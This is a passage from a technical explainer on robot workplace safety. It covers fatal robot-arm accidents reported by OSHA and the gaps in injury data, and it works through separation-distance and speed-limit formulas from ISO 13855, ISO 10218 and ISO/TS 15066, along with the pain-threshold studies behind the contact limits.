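The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* repeats OSHA's account of an accident on 29 March 2018 that killed a 63-year-old worker. The worker entered a robotic cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor, then told the robot operator to restart the equipment so that the worker could watch it run and confirm that the problem was fixed. The cell's three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered the pod of one of the robots. The robot moved downwards, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig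 pierced the worker's skull.

No malfunction appears in the account. The operator restarted the robots because the worker asked, and two uneventful cycles may have made the third seem safe. The account leaves unclear whether entering the pod should have triggered a stop and why the robot kept moving.

Lockout could have protected the worker during the adjustment, but not during the test run, because the robot needs power to move. The test run therefore needs its own row in the hazard list and its own protection. If the robot has to run at full speed, the technician should watch from outside, through a window or on a camera. If the technician has to be close, the robot should be in manual mode at reduced speed, and the technician should hold an enabling device.

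Sensor faults recur in accounts of robot accidents. In June 2016, the assembly line at the Ajin plant in Alabama stopped, and Regina Allen Elsea, aged 20, entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA said the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

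SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. The interlock's entrance sensors stopped the robot when he went in to clean a sensor, but a co-worker who didn't know he was still inside reset the machine from the control panel.

In another accident OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the sensor's normal signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. For every task inside a cell, the team should therefore ask what condition would make a paused robot resume and who or what could trigger it.

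### Why few reported injuries do not establish a low rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours of exposure, and none of these studies has the hours. The 77 severe accidents in OSHA's reports come to about ten a year. That could mean a very low injury rate or a worrying one, depending on how many people worked near robots and for how long.

Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But they lacked reliable employee counts, so they could not rule out that fewer people were working near robots. Deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level over 26 years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The death rate per robot may well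 have fallen, but this comparison sets American deaths against global installations and doesn't account for how much time people spent within reach of the robots.

Many injuries never enter the records. OSHA's severe injury reports leave out a broken finger treated without a hospital admission. Ohio's claims data leave out many self-employed workers and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers do not file claims because they fear retaliation. None of the three studies covers near misses or injuries to members of the public. Sprovieri describes one injury that a workplace database would leave out. At a Moscow chess tournament in 2022, a small tabletop robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger when he reached for a piece before the robot had finished its move.

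Even injuries that reach a database may be hard to find. The classification behind Layne's census data had no code reserved for robots, although the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering one when Layne wrote. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues add in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot accidents happen.

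These gaps matter most for robots that work without fences. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to involve traditional industrial robots, and the study ends in 2017. There were few collaborative arms for most of that period, and the records often do not identify the type of robot. A supplier who says that collaborative arms hardly feature in the death records may therefore be right, but this is little evidence that they are safe.

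A clean record at one site is weak evidence of safety too. Suppose 20 arms each share a workspace with people for 2,000 hours in their first year, and nobody gets hurt. Those 40,000 hours rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one injury per 13,000 hours, so the site's true average could still be three injuries a year.

The site can collect better evidence by logging the hours people and robots work in the same space, every protective stop a person triggers, and every near miss. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. SafeWork NSW calls for a new risk assessment after any incident or near miss, and whenever the workspace or the process changes.

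## Calculating how far apart machine and person must stay

For some of the hazards on the list, the safeguard will be stopping the machine before anyone reaches it. The person keeps walking, and the machine may keep moving toward them, while the sensor responds, the controller sends its command and the brakes take hold. The separation distance has to cover all of that movement. If it is too short, someone can touch a moving machine even though every component worked as specified, while too long a distance makes the machine stop repeatedly for people who were never in danger.

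### A fixed sensor in front of a fixed hazard

ISO 13855 is the general standard on where to place protective sensors. The simplest case is a light curtain in front of a machine that stays in one place. The edition before 2024 used this rule:

S = K·T + C

S is the smallest permitted distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is the assumed speed of approach, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the time from someone breaking the beam until the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the curtain responds. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give C in millimetres as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

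Suppose the curtain detects objects of 30 mm and the machine takes 0.4 seconds to stop. C is then 128 mm, and at an approach speed of 2.0 m/s the distance is 928 mm. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, designers may use 1.6 m/s instead when the result at 2.0 m/s is over 500 mm, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. This reduces the distance to 768 mm.

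The 2024 edition changed the rule to S = K·T + D_DS + Z. D_DS replaces C and depends on how far someone can reach over, through or under the detection field, as Controls Drives Automation reports. The designer uses the largest applicable figure. Z covers installation-specific factors such as measurement error, reflections and brakes that lose torque. Papers from 2026 still use the older form, so anyone checking a calculation needs to know which edition it follows.

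The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) limits the rule to people aged 14 and over and does not cover running, jumping or falling. It also covers the gap that a long distance leaves between the curtain and the machine. An adult can stand undetected in a gap of 768 mm, so the designer has to prevent a restart while someone is inside, for example by putting the reset button where nobody can reach it from the gap.

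If a standard for a particular type of machine sets its own distances, those take precedence. For industrial robots, that standard is ISO 10218-2:2025. Hartmann and colleagues note that its distance formulas for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) are in Annex L, which is binding.

### When the person and the robot are both moving

A light curtain marks a fixed line. With SSM, the required gap changes with the speeds of the person and the robot. This protective separation distance, S_p, has six terms:

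S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels until the robot is still.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a person can reach past the sensor before it responds.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake. At constant deceleration, the arm's average speed while braking is half its starting speed. The last three terms add up to 0.32 m.

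| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance, S_s | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Reach and position errors, C + Z_d + Z_r | given | 0.32 m |
| **Protective separation distance, S_p** | | **1.21 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total, while the robot's movement adds only 0.25 m. Braking time matters so much because the person keeps walking while the arm stops. If the arm takes 0.6 seconds to brake from the same speed, the distance rises by 0.63 m to 1.84 m. The person covers 0.48 m of that increase and the robot 0.15 m.

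ISO 13855 now includes a formula for moving hazards, which can be used to check the six-term example. It adds a term for the machine's travel to the fixed-sensor rule. Pilz gives this term as the starting speed times the total time, minus the distance saved by braking. In the example, that is 1.0 × 0.4 − ½ × 3.33 × 0.3², or 0.25 m, the same as S_r and S_s together. The formula also adds a small distance for a machine that is still speeding up while the control system reacts. The six-term example leaves this out because it assumes a steady speed.

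### The highest speed at a given gap

A controller usually has to do this calculation in reverse, using the measured gap to work out how fast the robot may go.

Let v be the robot's speed towards the person, v_h the person's speed, T_r the reaction time and a the robot's deceleration. Let A stand for the three allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r. Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds and covers v²/2a metres, so the smallest safe gap S is:

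S = v_h·(T_r + v/a) + v·T_r + v²/2a + A

Multiplying by 2a and collecting the terms in v gives a quadratic equation:

v² + 2·(v_h + a·T_r)·v − 2a·(S − A − v_h·T_r) = 0

Its positive solution is the speed limit:

v = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − A)) − a·T_r − v_h

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula. In the worked example, the arm slows by 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds, so its deceleration, a, is 3.33 m/s².

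| Measured gap | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.79 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 1.31 m/s |
| 1.21 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.49 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.48 m | 0 |

The robot's speed limit reaches zero while the person is still 0.48 m away, because the allowances (0.32 m) and the distance the person walks during the reaction time (0.16 m) add up to the whole gap.

The formula limits only the speed towards the person, so an arm moving away does not have to slow down. But an arm has several joints, and its elbow may swing towards someone while its gripper retreats. Tonola and colleagues therefore calculate the closing speed for many pairs of points, one on the robot and one on the body, and apply the strictest result.

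The speed limit depends strongly on the assumed deceleration. If the arm brakes half as hard as assumed, its limit at 1.21 m is 0.59 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. Constant deceleration is also a simplification, so the integrator should check the calculated limits against measured stops at several speeds.

### Measuring the inputs, and how they go wrong

Stopping time is the input that most needs measuring. Pilz advises using the highest of ten measurements, which is safer than the average because a person may arrive during the slowest stop. The alternative to measuring is to add the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.

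Load and arm position both affect stopping, so a technician who tests with an empty gripper close to the base will record a shorter stop than the robot makes at full stretch with a heavy part. Hartmann and colleagues report that robot makers must now supply stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension, including data for stops in which the motors keep their power. The requirement applies only to robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. For robots with such a function, the integrator can use that function's limit.

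Suppose that, in the worked example, the technician records a braking time of 0.3 seconds and the integrator sets the distance at 1.21 m, but the loaded arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop. A person who walks straight at the arm will meet it while it is still moving at about 0.3 m/s. If reach and position errors have used up the 0.32 m allowance, the arm will be moving at almost 0.6 m/s at contact.

Delays before braking are easy to leave out because they are spread over several devices. Ding and colleagues list them for a cell in which a light curtain stops a two-legged robot by radio:

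| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

An integrator who took only the curtain's 11 ms from its data sheet would miss up to 109 ms of other delays, in which a walking person covers 17 cm. The paper's worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio link takes no more than 39 ms. The link may take up to 192 ms before the system treats it as lost and stops the robot. A worst-case calculation should use that cut-off, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds, and the person covers another 24 cm.

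The carried workpiece is part of the hazard, so the gap is the distance from the person to the nearest part of the arm, tool or load. If a panel sticks out 0.4 m beyond the gripper towards the person and the system measures 1.21 m to the gripper, the controller allows 1 m/s. The real gap is only 0.81 m, for which the speed limit is 0.5 m/s. If the arm swings round, the far edge of the panel also moves faster than the gripper.

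The same mistake can happen on the human side. Many camera systems reduce a person to a skeleton of 18 points that ends at the wrists. The fingertips can then be closer to the robot than any point the system tracks, so the allowance has to cover the length of a hand as well as the camera's error.

Some calculations count only one party's movement when both the person and the robot are moving. In the worked example, the correct distance is 1.21 m. Applying the fixed-sensor rule to a moving arm counts the person's travel but not the robot's, and gives 0.96 m. Counting only the robot's stopping distance gives 0.57 m. Ding and colleagues describe this problem in their own cell, where the robot can move towards the light curtain as a person approaches from the other side. They limit the problem by restricting the robot's speed and where it may go.

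An assessor should be able to find these inputs in writing. The integrator's handbook now has to state the stopping distances for an SSM application and how many people the application allows for.

### What the distance costs in output

A robot that slows or stops whenever someone is near does less work. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often. The paper also cites a method, tested in simulation or a laboratory, that continuously recalculates the safety zone from the robot's dynamics. This method cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones.

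Changing the robot's route can recover output while keeping the speed limit. Tonola and colleagues built a planner that estimates how long each possible path would take once the safety system had slowed the robot down, then picks the fastest. A longer path that stays clear of the person is often faster than a short one that passes close by. The planner can revise its choice up to five times a second.

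The team tested the planner on a robot arm that shared a table with a person, with 50 simulated runs and 20 real ones for each condition. The person stayed near the robot for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. With ordinary speed and separation monitoring, the robot waited until the person left. In the 20-second simulations, the new planner cut execution time by about 60%. The advantage was smaller on the real robot, which ran at 30% of its top speed and often had not reached the rerouted part of its path by the time the person left.

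This method keeps the original guarantee because a separate safety module still applies the speed limit on whatever path the planner chooses. A poor path makes the task take longer but does not bring the robot closer to a person than the formula allows.

### Predicting the person's movement

The formula for S_p assumes that the person could start walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s at any moment, so it requires the same distance even when they are standing still or backing away. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a prediction based on the person's measured speed and acceleration.

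A *control barrier function* is a number that is positive while a system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. Here the function, h, is the smallest gap predicted during an emergency stop, minus a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

With the study's γ of 9.65 per second, h may shrink at up to 4.8 m/s when it is 0.5 m, but at only 0.48 m/s when it is 0.05 m. The permitted rate falls to zero as h does, so in theory h never becomes negative. Every 2 milliseconds, the controller searches for the joint accelerations that best serve the robot's task while meeting this condition.

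The team compared two versions with ordinary SSM in 15,000-second simulations that all used the same recording of human movement. The first version lets the robot dodge freely. The second also lets it slow down along its path, and limits how far it may stray.

| | Ordinary SSM | Barrier, free to dodge | Barrier, limited deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
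| Average speed factor (1 = planned speed) | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |

The nineteenfold gain in laps, from 41 to 789, calls for some caution. The average speed factor rose only about fivefold, and the paper does not explain the difference. The version without the limit also dodged into the operator's workspace, and the version with it still missed about one target point in fourteen. The published limit for the first two joints is 4.43 radians, or about 254 degrees, which would hardly restrain an arm. Either the figure is a misprint or something else in the design explains the better accuracy.

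The paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but this guarantee is weaker than the original one because it depends on the prediction being right. With the study's settings (a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s²), the ordinary rule requires 1.48 m between a person and a robot approaching at 1 m/s. If the person is standing still, the new method predicts that they will stay there and requires only 0.60 m. A person who then set off at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.88 m before the robot stopped. Nobody reaches walking speed instantly, but the allowance for unpredicted movement is only 0.25 m. The robot might avoid contact by backing away, if it could reverse in time.

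In the team's test with a real robot and live tracking, h was sometimes negative while the robot was still moving towards the person. The team explains that h had fallen faster than the robot could physically reverse, and suggests a larger allowance, which would make the method safer but lose some of the gain in output. They also chose the controller's settings with an automatic search that tried to minimise safety violations along with tracking errors, whereas the ordinary rule treats any violation as a failure, however much it raises output.

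Reliability is also a problem, because the controller ran in Python on an ordinary desktop processor, which has no performance level. A company could add a certified monitor that enforces the ordinary distance, but that monitor would stop the robot in many of the situations where the new method saves time. For now, the method is promising as a controller but does not replace Annex L.

### Resetting the zones from observed occupancy

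Bajrami and colleagues change the size of the zone around the robot without modifying its controller. Their method is for cells in which a laser scanner monitors a *protective field*, where the robot must stop, and a surrounding *warning field*, where it slows down.

A larger protective field gives the robot more room to stop, so it can run faster. But the field also detects more passers-by, and each stop and restart takes time. Shrinking the field reduces the number of stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder, and hard braking may damage a heavy load or its fixture. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

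The researchers mounted a depth camera in each of two working production cells and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from people passing through. It then replayed the recorded movements against each permissible field size, counted the stops each would have caused, and recommended the size with the least lost time. In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

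The paper does not give the braking data for that cell. With the figures from the worked example, the smaller distance would lower the speed limit from about 1.55 m/s to 1.25 m/s. Output can still rise if the robot stops less often.

This method can keep the original guarantee. Each candidate field must still allow for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time and the full braking distance, and the occupancy data only help choose among fields that pass. The camera has no connection to the safety controls, so a tracking error can produce a poor recommendation but cannot disable the scanner. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, updates the risk assessment and repeats the acceptance tests.

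The guarantee would no longer hold if someone used the occupancy map to justify leaving part of the floor unprotected, because the map only shows where people went during a few shifts. A cleaner who comes once a month may not appear on it but is still an exposed person. An assessor should also check that the robot's speed limit was lowered when the protective field was reduced, and that the new limit is based on measured stopping distances, because the optimiser uses an estimated relation between speed and distance.

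The researchers acknowledge that two cells are too few to show what other factories could expect. They could not persuade any other companies to take part, partly because of concerns about data protection. The two that did were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests. In the German survey, only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with such data. The researchers suggest choosing the field at the planning stage, before a design has been approved. But a new cell has no traffic to record, and the two cells in the study differed enough that a field chosen for one cell could not simply be copied to another.

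## Setting force and speed limits where contact is allowed

In the worked example above, speed and separation monitoring (SSM) stops the arm while the person is still 0.48 m away, so it doesn't suit a task where a worker has to hold a panel while the arm drives in the screws. Power and force limiting (PFL) lets the arm keep moving close to the worker. The integrator has to convert the force and pressure limits for each part of the body into a speed, then measure whether the real robot, with its tool and load, stays within the force and pressure limits.

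### Trapped and free contact

*Quasi-static* contact traps the body part, as when a gripper presses a hand against a table, and the force can last. In *transient* contact, the body part can move away, as when an arm knocks a worker's shoulder, and the force lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one, so the standard allows about twice the force and pressure in transient contact, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

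*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 force limits for trapped contact. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the same force limits along with the pressure limits, which vary between points within a body region.

| Body region | Force, trapped | Force, free | Pressure, trapped |
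|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no increase | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | no increase | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 140–210 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

The limits for the head and face do not increase for a short blow. They are based on the onset of pain, which is a poor guide to the worst head and face injuries. A blow can cause concussion by jerking the head, and an eye is far easier to injure than a cheek. Keeping the arm's path away from people's heads is better than relying on the 65 N limit. The layout should account for a worker whose face comes level with the table when she bends to pick up a dropped screw.

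The distinction between trapped and free contact is less clear in practice. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defined the two types partly by whether the person can move away and partly by how long the force lasts. Many arms now back off when they detect a contact, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. An integrator who classes this as transient may calculate the speed as if the trapped hand could move.

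The limits are now in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. Hartmann and colleagues report that the annex is informative, although power and force limiting (PFL) is part of the binding text. An integrator can therefore justify other limits, including stricter ones.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The standard's contact model has two masses connected by a spring. The masses are the effective masses of the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H, in the collision. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue.

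When the robot hits a stationary person at speed v, the tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The force peaks at that moment. The calculation combines the two masses into a single *reduced mass*, μ:

μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is:

E = ½·μ·v²

A spring compressed by a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

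v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off or stays in contact, because the force has already peaked.

For the robot's mass, the standard takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts that carries a 2 kg gripper and workpiece counts as 10 kg. Suppose it hits a person's chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m:

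μ = 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg

v_max = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

At that speed the arm has 1.96 joules of kinetic energy. At the peak, 0.39 joules remain as motion of the arm and the body together, and the other 1.57 joules have compressed the chest by about 11 mm.

The next table repeats the calculation for other contacts with the same arm. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's 10 kg.

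| Contact | Body mass | Stiffness | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | infinite | 25 N/mm | 140 N | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand, free | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | infinite | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Face, free | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | 0.14 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot arm pushes it aside before much energy builds up in the tissue. If a table behind the hand traps it, the permitted speed falls by a factor of eight. According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard lowers the force limit for trapped contact but does not change the mass of the body part in the formula. For the hand, that would permit 0.68 m/s, four times the speed that a trapped hand can tolerate.

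The formula limits the speed at which the robot and person approach each other, so the person's speed counts too. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds the chest limit. Where people reach or walk towards a moving arm, the integrator should subtract their likely speed from the limit to get the arm's maximum speed.

The robot's effective mass also changes with its posture and the direction of impact. For one Franka Emika arm, the standard's rule gives 5.5 kg, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kg from the arm's dynamics in their test position. The rule is usually conservative, but Zanella and colleagues warn that in some postures the true mass is higher than the rule gives, so the calculated speed limit is too high.

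### How a sharp edge defeats a gentle arm

A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. IBF Solutions explains that force usually matters for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure for contact with edges on tools and workpieces. On the back of the hand, where the lower pressure limit is 190 N/cm², pressure becomes the stricter limit when the contact area is below about 0.7 cm².

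Suppose the arm is holding a metal bracket, and an edge 20 mm long and 1 mm wide presses on a trapped hand. The area is 0.2 cm², so the pressure limit allows only 38 N, and the maximum allowed speed drops from 0.16 to 0.04 m/s. If the arm's collision detection stops it at 140 N, as the force limit permits, the pressure will already be almost four times the limit. The arm's padding and light weight don't prevent this. The calculation also assumes that the force spreads evenly along the edge. If it doesn't, the peak pressure will be even higher.

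Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, measured how an object's shape affects the force at which pain begins. They swung two metal impactors, neither sharp enough to cut, at volunteers' upper arms. The comparison value for the onset of pain was 272 N with a cylinder of 40 mm radius and 168 N with a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 mm.

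Kirschner and colleagues note that, under the specification, sharp contact should be avoided in all cases, so slowing the arm is not an acceptable safeguard against a blade or a raw sheet-metal edge. The integrator can round the edge, fit a gripper that covers it, or use SSM to stop the arm before anyone touches it.

### Measuring the real contact

A force measuring device simulates the body part with a force sensor behind a spring and padding that match the part's stiffness. A pressure-sensitive film on the surface shows where the force concentrates. The technician fixes the device where a hand could be trapped, then runs the robot into it at working speed with the real tool and load. The device records how the force changes over time. The peak in the first half second has to stay below the transient limit, and the force after that has to stay below the quasi-static limit. For a hand, those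 limits are 280 N and 140 N.

Kirschner and colleagues used such a device to test the formula on four commercial arms. They treated the hand as trapped but allowed the short-contact limit of 280 N, which gave speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. In the middle of the test area, the four arms produced 289 to 427 N, all above the limit. Further out, they produced 228 to 292 N. With a more exact mass estimate for the Franka arm, the formula permitted 0.55 m/s, and the force rose to 413 N. The team did not test the formula's speeds for a free hand, about 1.25 m/s, because they expected forces above the device's 500 N maximum.

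The formula was too cautious for a trapped back. At the speeds calculated for trapped contact, the forces were between 147 and 311 N, below the limit of 420 N. The formula is inaccurate partly because it treats the arm as a coasting weight. A real arm's motors keep pushing until the controller detects the contact and stops them, and how long that takes depends on the arm's sensors, controller and posture.

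The formula is therefore useful for planning a cell, but accepting one requires measurements, which take time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a compliant speed for one position and one body part, so three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. They argue that repeating this after every change makes flexible cells uneconomical, and propose publishing maps of the forces each arm produces at different speeds and positions. A map would give the technician a good starting speed, but it would not show how a new gripper changes the forces.

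An assessor should ask which contact points the technician measured and why. A test in the most convenient spot gives little information about the place where the arm comes down on the table.

### The experiments behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a metal probe 14 mm square against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body until it began to hurt. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that the force limits came from a survey of older literature and were meant to be preliminary.

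Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people of working age at 28 points on the body, leaving out the neck muscle because the doctors feared nerve damage. For trapped contact, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe in at 1 mm per second, and the volunteer pressed a switch on first feeling slight pain. For free contact, the team swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before the impact.

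With a blunt probe, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force from an impact as from slow pressure, which supports the standard's factor of two. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across body points, so doubling the slow-pressure limit sets the impact limit too high for some of them. Many of the limits the team proposed are much lower than the standard's. For a blow to the breastbone, they proposed 110 N instead of 280 N, which would cut the speed allowed for chest contact in the worked example from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s.

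The impact study by Han and colleagues came out between the two. It covered 37 men aged 19 to 32.

| Limit for a free blow | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder | 272 N | 311 N |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues, 30 mm foam disc | 115 N | 204 N |

Some of the spread comes from differences in method. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place, while Han and colleagues let it move, and the participant groups differed in age and sex. Even so, the threshold for the same muscle varied by more than a factor of two, so a single force figure for each body region can only be approximate.

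The pressure limits are in doubt too. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz method on a control group of 11 people and found much lower thresholds. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 49 N/cm², against 335 in the Mainz data. Eleven people are too few to be conclusive, but *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points, and its results were closer to Behrens's than to the Mainz data.

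### Do the limits protect people?

The standard sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the people tested began to feel pain before the pressure reached the limit. The choice of percentile greatly affects the limit. For blunt, slow pressure on the breastbone, in a workforce that is 70% male, the equation that Behrens and colleagues fitted to their data gives a 75th percentile of about 80 N. A limit that kept nine out of ten workers free of pain would be about 30 N, roughly a fifth of the standard's 140 N.

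The main defence of the limits, however, is that contact can cause pain without causing injury. In the clamping study by Han and colleagues, 40 men in their twenties let the pressure build until they could bear no more. Pain began below the standard's force limit at 28 of the 29 points tested, and became unbearable only above it at 28 of the 29. A few men had reddened skin or minor bruises, but a specialist judged that none needed treatment. Han and colleagues conclude that limits based on bearable pain would make robots more productive at little extra risk. Evidence from 40 healthy young men is too limited to support that conclusion, but it does suggest that the present limits for slow pressure prevent serious injury in people like them.

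Behrens and colleagues report that early studies put the onset of bruising or swelling at roughly three times the onset of pain. This margin may not hold everywhere. For a blow to the shoulder joint, the standard allows 420 N, more than four times the 100 N they proposed as a pain limit. Strapping the volunteers down may have made the 100 N figure too low, but until someone resolves the difference, a careful integrator would stay well below 420 N.

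The studies included no children and excluded people with relevant health problems. This matters less in a factory, where workers are adults fit enough to work, although some are older or more easily hurt than the volunteers. Women also had lower thresholds than men at many points on the body. On the fitted equation, the breastbone limit would be about 51 N for an all-female team and 97 N for an all-male one. People in shops, hospitals and care homes can include children and people with health problems, so a supplier who quotes these limits for a robot in such a place has no evidence that they protect the people there.

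Using injury as the measure instead would require data that hardly exist. Researchers cannot injure volunteers on purpose, and Zanella and colleagues note that most injury thresholds come from corpses, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about mild injuries in living people. They add that the standards neglect long or repeated contact, such as carrying a load with a robot all day, which might strain a worker without exceeding a collision limit.

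### Choosing between stopping and gentle contact

Power and force limiting (PFL) can make a robot slow. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka arm without a tool. If the only body part the arm could hit was known to be a chest that was free to move, the arm could average about 1.5 m/s. If the body part and the risk of trapping it were unknown, the limit was 0.10 m/s.

SSM suits heavy arms, sharp or hot tools, and cells that people enter only occasionally. It also suits machines that might fall on someone, such as humanoids, because no speed setting limits the force of a fall. SSM needs floor space and reliable sensors, and Tonola and colleagues note that it becomes inefficient when people often work close to the robot. PFL suits light arms with rounded tools and blunt parts, in jobs where a worker's hands are near the robot for much of the shift.

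The two can also be combined. The arm moves fast while nobody is near, slows as a person approaches, and continues at a contact-safe speed instead of stopping. With the figures from the SSM example and the 10 kg arm above, the separation rule would slow the arm to 0.16 m/s at a gap of about 0.58 m, and the arm could then continue at that speed even with a hand on the table. This slowdown is then itself a safety function. It must finish before contact is possible, and if the sensor fails, the arm must drop to the contact-safe speed or stop.

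In the moulding cell from the hazard list, the arm could run fast beside the moulding machine and slow to 0.16 m/s over the trimmer's table. That would work only if the plastic housings had cooled enough to touch and had no sharp edges. Otherwise the arm should wait until the trimmer's hands are clear.

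## Allowing for people who move unexpectedly

The arm speeds up because the trimmer's hands are clear of the table, but half a second later she reaches back for a part she has dropped. The separation formula allows for someone moving towards the machine, but only at an assumed speed and only if the sensor can detect them. People can move faster than assumed or go undetected, so the designer has to decide how much of this behaviour to allow for.

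### Five kinds of surprise

Some people move faster than the designer assumed. They run to answer an alarm, lunge for a falling part, or trip.

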